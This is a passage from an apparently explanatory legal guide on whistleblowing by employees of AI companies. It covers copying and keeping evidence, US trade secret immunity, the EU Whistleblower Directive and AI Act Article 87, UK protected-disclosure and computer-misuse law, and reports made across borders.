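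In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing from the employee. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, but the judge can extend it. Counsel can often avoid a dispute by agreeing not to use or share the files, with an express exception for confidential communications with the government. The injunction in *Loftus* lacked that exception.

IPWatchdog advises companies to sue before the employee does. Of the four cases it reviewed in 2020, the only employee who won on the immunity at the outset had sued before her employer did. But Pircio won in 2021 even though the companies sued him first. Suing first also requires the employee to have a claim of their own, and it reveals to the company what the employee knows.

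A company that asks for a forensic inspection usually wants a full copy of the employee's phone, laptop and accounts. The employee's lawyer can propose that a neutral examiner search only for listed file names or file fingerprints (hashes), and that the lawyer remove privileged messages before the company sees any results. Without that step, the company might read the employee's messages to the lawyer or a regulator. An employee who faces a criminal investigation needs separate legal advice before handing over a device or answering questions about it. An employee who refuses a court-ordered inspection without a legal ground can face penalties for contempt.

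The claims for breach and conversion can survive even when the immunity applies. IPWatchdog notes that the judge in *Loftus* found Unum likely to succeed on its conversion claim. Peter Menell argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that this claim should have been dismissed with the trade secret claims, because the federal court would have had no other basis for hearing it. That would only move some disputes to state court, where a company can bring a conversion claim. Menell also thinks Loftus should have recovered his legal fees for a claim made in bad faith, but this is hard to accept because Unum didn't know what Loftus had taken.

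If the company fires the employee for taking files, the copying may be its strongest defense. Outten & Golden's *The Double-Edged Sword of Taking Company Documents* (2017) warns that documents can prove retaliation but also give the employer a legitimate reason for discipline. The employee can answer that the company tolerated similar copying or changed its explanation over time. The dates of the company's own documents can also help the employee. Bio-Rad said it fired Wadler for poor performance, and its chief executive produced a critical review of him. The chief executive said he had written it two months before the firing but never given it to Wadler. Wadler contended that the review was written after the firing, and the jury found that the company had retaliated.

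An employee has only 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Waiting for the company's lawsuit to end could mean missing that deadline.

### Leaving the company with evidence

The hardest conflict often comes on the employee's last day, when the contract requires them to return everything and the duty to preserve evidence forbids them to destroy anything that may matter in a lawsuit. An employee who trusts the company to keep its records can often satisfy both duties by returning the documents. But that trust may be misplaced, because the people who receive the files may also have ordered the misuse.

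An employee who has taken nothing avoids most of this. Counsel can send the company a letter demanding that it preserve certain logs, or ask an agency to make the demand. A letter from counsel is quicker, but the company learns from it that someone is preparing a case and roughly what they know. Going through an agency may keep the report quiet for longer, but the agency can take weeks to act. If a log entry will be deleted on April 8, counsel has to weigh the risk of alerting an executive against the risk of losing the entry.

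If the employee already has copies, counsel should take custody of them before the departure. Counsel can then return company devices and originals, and hold only the copies that the employee needs to report or prove a suspected violation. If the company objects, counsel can offer to give a sealed set to a neutral custodian or the court. This costs money and gives up some control over the files, but it addresses the company's fear that the employee will use them elsewhere. Keeping copies this way would still breach a clause that requires the return of every copy. Counsel would have to argue that public policy excuses the breach, and no law clearly guarantees that a judge will agree.

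Keeping another copy at home only weakens the employee's position, but they should not wipe a phone or reset a laptop to get rid of it. Wiping a device can look like an attempt to hide evidence, even if the employee only meant to delete family photos. Nor should they delete files that a work account has synced to a personal phone until their lawyer has agreed with the company on how to remove them.

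If the company insists on a signed statement that the employee has returned everything, and won't accept an exception for copies held by their lawyer or the government, the employee can decline to sign, though that may cost them severance pay. At the exit interview, they can say their lawyer will answer questions about documents. This may make the company suspicious, but a false answer would be much harder to explain later.

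## The rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

If the engineer in the invented case worked in Paris, she could copy the log entry with less fear of a lawsuit, because European Union law protects gathering evidence as well as disclosing it. In London, her contract could not stop her from making a protected report, but no statute would excuse copying the log entry. Neither EU nor UK law offers much protection for a report to another country's authorities.

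### Article 21 of the Whistleblower Directive

The EU's main whistleblowing law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. Member states must write a directive's rules into their own law, so an employee in court relies mainly on national legislation, such as that of France or Germany. Member states may protect whistleblowers more than the directive requires.

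The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees and former staff who learn of a breach through their work. They need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and within the directive's scope. They can report inside the company or go straight to their country's designated authority. Recital 32 in the preamble makes their motives irrelevant, so an employee doesn't face the American argument over the word "solely".

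Under Article 21(2), a person who reports in line with the directive violates no restriction on disclosure and incurs no liability "of any kind" for the report, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Article 21(7) lets them ask a court to dismiss a suit on this basis, including one over trade secrets, copyright or data protection. It also treats disclosures of trade secrets as lawful if they meet the directive's conditions.

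Article 21(3) protects whistleblowers who copy documents more strongly than American law does. They aren't liable for acquiring or accessing the information they report, unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence". Recital 92 explains that this protects people who copy documents they may lawfully see, or remove them from the premises, even if a contract makes the documents company property. It also protects people who read a colleague's emails or open files they don't normally use, if this creates only civil, administrative or employment liability. National law still governs criminal liability for hacking or trespass.

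Little separates opening an unfamiliar file from hacking, and each country draws the line differently. In France, fraudulently entering a computer system can bring up to three years in prison. Article 122-9 of the French Penal Code excuses whistleblowers who take documents, but only if they learned of the contents lawfully and then report them properly. An engineer who reads a log for work and copies one entry fits these conditions much better than someone who searches an executive's folder. It is less clear whether the article also excuses a separate computer offense.

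Article 21 sets no page limit, but it protects a person's acquisition of information only if they go on to report it. If the engineer copied a month of logs and sent the authority one entry, the wording wouldn't cover the rest. An employee in Paris therefore has nearly as much reason as one in California to choose carefully what to copy. The directive doesn't settle whether she may keep a copy after reporting.

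Article 24 prevents employers from using a contract or a pre-dispute arbitration agreement to limit these rights. If an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, Article 21(5) presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify its actions. The directive can also protect a disclosure to the public, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the breach may pose an imminent danger. But it leaves in place the rules on classified information and legal privilege.

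### Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive

Companies in the EU sue over trade secrets under national laws that implement the Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943). The directive's definition of unlawful acquisition expressly includes unauthorized copying of files that contain a secret, so an EU company, unlike an American one, doesn't have to argue that the copying breached a duty of secrecy.

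Under Article 5(b) of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, a court must dismiss a trade secret claim if the employee acquired, used or disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. Misconduct need not be illegal, and the article does not list permitted recipients.

Article 5(b) could therefore help the safety tester who warns officials about a lawful release of a model that gives expert help with pathogens. In the United States, the company could sue that tester over the secrets in the transcripts. In the EU, the tester could argue that the release was misconduct, though a company that had tested the model honestly and followed every rule would have a good counterargument. Article 5(b) is a defence only against trade secret claims, so it wouldn't protect the tester from being fired. The employee's purpose also matters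 under Article 5(b), unlike under the Whistleblower Directive.

### The AI Act and the AI Office

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). It took effect as planned on August 2, 2026. An amending regulation in force since late July postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change Article 87 (EUR-Lex). The European Commission's AI Office also began enforcing the act on August 2, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

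An employee punished for an earlier report is in a weaker position. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) explains that the directive didn't automatically cover AI Act reports before August, though it could cover those that also involved product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the directive applied all along because the AI Act is itself a product safety law. That argument is reasonable, but if it is right, it is hard to see why the legislature needed Article 87.

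The AI Office has taken reports through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* since November 2025. The tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. They can send supporting documents and answer questions without giving their names. Pingen reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within 14 whether the matter is within its powers. It aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Three staff members receive all the reports, according to AIWI, which gave limited advice on the tool's policies.

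The directive defines a "competent authority" as a national one, but Article 6(4) gives the same protection to people who report to EU bodies, such as the AI Office.

The July amendments may also reduce employees' need to copy anything. They allow the AI Office to order a company to retain data and documents, and to enter business premises in the EU and copy records there. An employee who knows that a log will be deleted in three weeks can tell the office, which can order the company to keep it. But these powers mainly concern AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and inspectors can't enter premises outside the EU, such as a US data center.

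### AI dangers that EU law may not reach

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. This is a serious gap for employees who report internal misuse. The two secret training runs in the invented case used an unreleased model, so they may have broken California's SB 53 without breaking the AI Act. The employee's best counterargument is that putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. That argument fails if the executive used the model only in California.

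The EU AI Act requires companies to protect the most powerful general-purpose models with adequate cybersecurity. An executive who steals the weights of a model already on the European market by copying them to an unsafe server may put the company in breach, but the duty is much harder to apply to an unreleased model.

The AI Act classifies AI systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but the amending regulation delayed the main duties for such systems until December 2, 2027. Data protection law may cover some misuse in the meantime. For example, compiling files on critics' political views from public posts may violate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and an employee could report it because the Whistleblower Directive covers privacy. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

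The directive's definition of a breach includes acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the EU rules it covers. An employee can rely on this to report a company that complies with a rule's wording while evading its purpose, but not to report a danger that no EU rule addresses. National law sometimes goes further. France protects people who report a threat to the general interest, even if nobody has broken the law.

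### Protected disclosures in the United Kingdom

The UK has left the EU and never had to adopt the Whistleblower Directive. Its own whistleblowing rules are in Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which Parliament added through the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*. They forbid employers from dismissing or otherwise harming a worker for making a "protected disclosure".

The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not be illegal, so a safety tester in London could report the pathogen model without identifying a law that was broken. Breaches of foreign law also count, so the tester could instead report a suspected violation of SB 53.

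Disclosures are easiest to protect when made to the employer, to a lawyer for legal advice, or to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on a government list. Each prescribed person takes reports about matters within its own remit, according to the official guide *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*. BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform* notes that technology had no specific prescribed person at the time of a review published in 2025. An employee with a privacy concern can go to the Information Commissioner, but one worried about a dangerous model may find no obvious regulator.

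Section 43J, reproduced in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer, including a settlement agreement, that would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. The section is simpler and stronger than the mix of American rules, but it has no provision on keeping documents. A clause that requires the return of files is probably still enforceable, unless the company uses it to block the report.

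Under section 43B(3) of the Employment Rights Act, a disclosure loses protection if making it is an offense. Giving classified material to an uncleared official could be an offense under the Official Secrets Act. Disclosing personal data without the company's consent can also be a crime, though data protection law has a public interest defense. The section applies only to the disclosure itself, so if an employee broke into a system to get the evidence, the later report could still qualify, but the employer could punish the break-in.

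In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher had hacked into his school's network to show that it was insecure. He then told the headteacher, who gave him a warning. The Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined him for the hacking and not for the disclosure, so UK whistleblowing law didn't protect him.

### Computer misuse and copied documents

Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person who knowingly gains unauthorized access to data on a computer can go to prison for up to two years. The act has no public interest defense.

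UK law is stricter than American law under *Van Buren* about files that an employee can open but shouldn't. In *R v Bow Street Magistrates, ex parte Allison* (1999), an American Express employee had looked up customer accounts that weren't assigned to her, and her accomplices used the details for fraud. She was able to open the accounts on the computer system, but the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that permission to view some accounts didn't extend to others of the same kind. An engineer in London who finds that an executive's folder has been left open by mistake, and knows she isn't allowed to read it, may therefore commit a crime by doing so.

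Copying a file that the employee may open is normally not a crime under that act, and English courts don't treat information as property that someone can steal. The company would sue for breach of confidence or contract instead. In *Imerman v Tchenguiz* (2010), a businessman's brother-in-law had copied files from a shared office server because the family feared that the businessman would hide assets in his divorce. The Court of Appeal ordered the return of the files. It held that the fear didn't excuse the copying, since the wife could have asked a judge for an order to preserve the evidence.

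English courts have been more lenient toward employees who disclose confidential documents to an appropriate recipient. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees gave the press internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a police breathalyzer. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because drivers risked wrongful conviction, even though the documents revealed no misconduct by the company. Unpublished test results for a dangerous AI model closely resemble those documents, so an employee who sent only the relevant results to a regulator would have a good defense to a claim for breach of confidence.

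Keeping the documents afterward is harder to justify. In 2021 the High Court ordered Ravinder Passi, Nissan's former global general counsel, to return documents he had kept for his whistleblowing case. He could ask for them through the tribunal's disclosure process.

### Reform in 2025 and 2026

The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the failures a worker may report, but it did not change the rules on evidence. *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, which the Department for Business and Trade commissioned from the accounting firm Grant Thornton, appeared in July 2025. According to BDBF, the suggestions for change included more prescribed persons for particular sectors, or one central body. A central body would help AI staff most, because they wouldn't have to guess which regulator handles a new kind of danger.

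The government has since promised only to "explore opportunities for reform", according to an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*. Ministers amended the list of prescribed persons in April 2026, so an employee should check the current version before reporting. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a separate review that recommends consulting on rewards for people who report fraud and economic crime.

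### The three systems compared

| Act | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a file | No federal computer crime if the employee may open it, whatever the reason | No liability for information later reported, unless the access is itself a crime | Crime if the employee knows they lack authority, even if the system lets them in |
| Copying it | Immunity doesn't mention copying; courts often ask whether it was reasonably necessary | Protected for information the employee then reports, unless the copying is itself a crime | No statutory protection; courts can order the return of copies |
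| Giving it to an authority | No trade secret liability if confidential and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation | Lawful if the employee reasonably believes it necessary to reveal a breach of the EU law covered | Protected from retaliation; public interest defense to a confidentiality claim |
| Contract terms | Void or unenforceable only under particular laws | Can't limit the directive's rights | Void if they prevent a protected disclosure |

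The EU's rule on copying is the best of the three for employees. They can know before they act that relevant evidence they may lawfully see is usually safe to copy, while an American employee may learn this only after years in court. UK law is better for reporting dangers that break no law, because it protects a report about anyone's safety whether or not the company broke a rule.

### An employee in London or Paris who reports to a US agency

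Suppose an engineer in the London office of an American AI company wants to send a run log to the FBI. The federal immunity doesn't require American citizenship or residence, so the engineer can probably rely on it if the company sues in the United States. The immunity has no effect on a claim under English law in a London court.

No American agency is an obvious prescribed person, so the engineer would need to meet the stricter British conditions for disclosures to others. They must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must show that going to that agency was reasonable. They must usually also have reported to the employer or a prescribed person first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This last condition may not apply if the failure is exceptionally serious. Hoping for an SEC award could count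 as acting for personal gain, because the act exempts only rewards payable under an "enactment", which normally means British legislation.

The engineer could also face criminal charges, a risk few employees would expect. Under section 2 of the National Security Act 2023, anyone who copies or discloses a trade secret without authorization, intending to benefit a foreign power, can be imprisoned for up to 14 years. The United States counts as a foreign power under the act. Charges seem very unlikely, because the engineer could answer that the report was meant to stop wrongdoing and a prosecution needs the Attorney General's consent. If a court did find an offense, section 43B(3) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 would also remove the engineer's employment protection.

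Protection fails sooner for an employee in Paris, because the FBI is neither a designated national authority nor an EU body. A confidential report to it therefore isn't a report under the Whistleblower Directive, and it isn't a public disclosure either. Oddly, an employee facing an emergency might be protected for telling the public but not for telling the FBI in confidence. Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive could still defeat a trade secret claim, because it doesn't restrict who may receive the information.

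France also has a 1968 "blocking statute" that forbids people to give foreign authorities certain economic or technical information, or evidence for foreign proceedings, except through channels that treaties and other laws allow. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine of €18,000. French law protects whistleblowers only if they receive no direct financial reward, so someone who claims an SEC award may lose that protection.

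American employment law is unlikely to protect either engineer's job. In *Daramola v. Oracle America* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the whistleblower protections of the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts didn't cover a Canadian who worked from Canada for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary. AIWI notes that 20 percent of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States, but an award doesn't make it unlawful to dismiss the recipient.

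Both engineers should first consult a local lawyer, and then consider reporting to a British regulator or the AI Office. If only the American agency can act, the lawyer can first ask it how to report without sending technical files. The agency can demand those files from the parent company in the United States.

### An employee in California who reports to Europe

The AI Office accepts reports from people outside the EU. But a Californian who uploads a secret log to the office's tool has no immunity from a trade secret suit at home, because the office's staff are foreign officials. The upload could also violate the federal economic espionage law, though it is uncertain whether an EU body counts as a foreign government or one of its instruments.

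Protection from retaliation is weak as well. AIWI explains that the directive protects people whose contracts are under EU law, which most Californian contracts are not. Section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code doesn't list foreign authorities as recipients. Section 1102.5 refers to "a government or law enforcement agency" without specifying an American one, but the employee must be reporting a violation of American law, so a breach of the AI Act alone wouldn't count. Protection for a report to a British regulator has the same weaknesses, and someone who lives and works in California can rarely bring a claim in a British employment tribunal.

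AIWI suggests that some American employees could be protected through the SEC if their information shows that the company misled its shareholders. They would have to report to the SEC separately, and the trade secret immunity still wouldn't cover disclosures to EU authorities.

The employee can reduce the danger by leaving trade secrets out of the report. With an American lawyer's help, they could tell the AI Office which model on the European market is involved, which duty the company may have broken and roughly when. The office could then demand the records itself. Even this description may breach a confidentiality agreement, so the lawyer should read the contract first.
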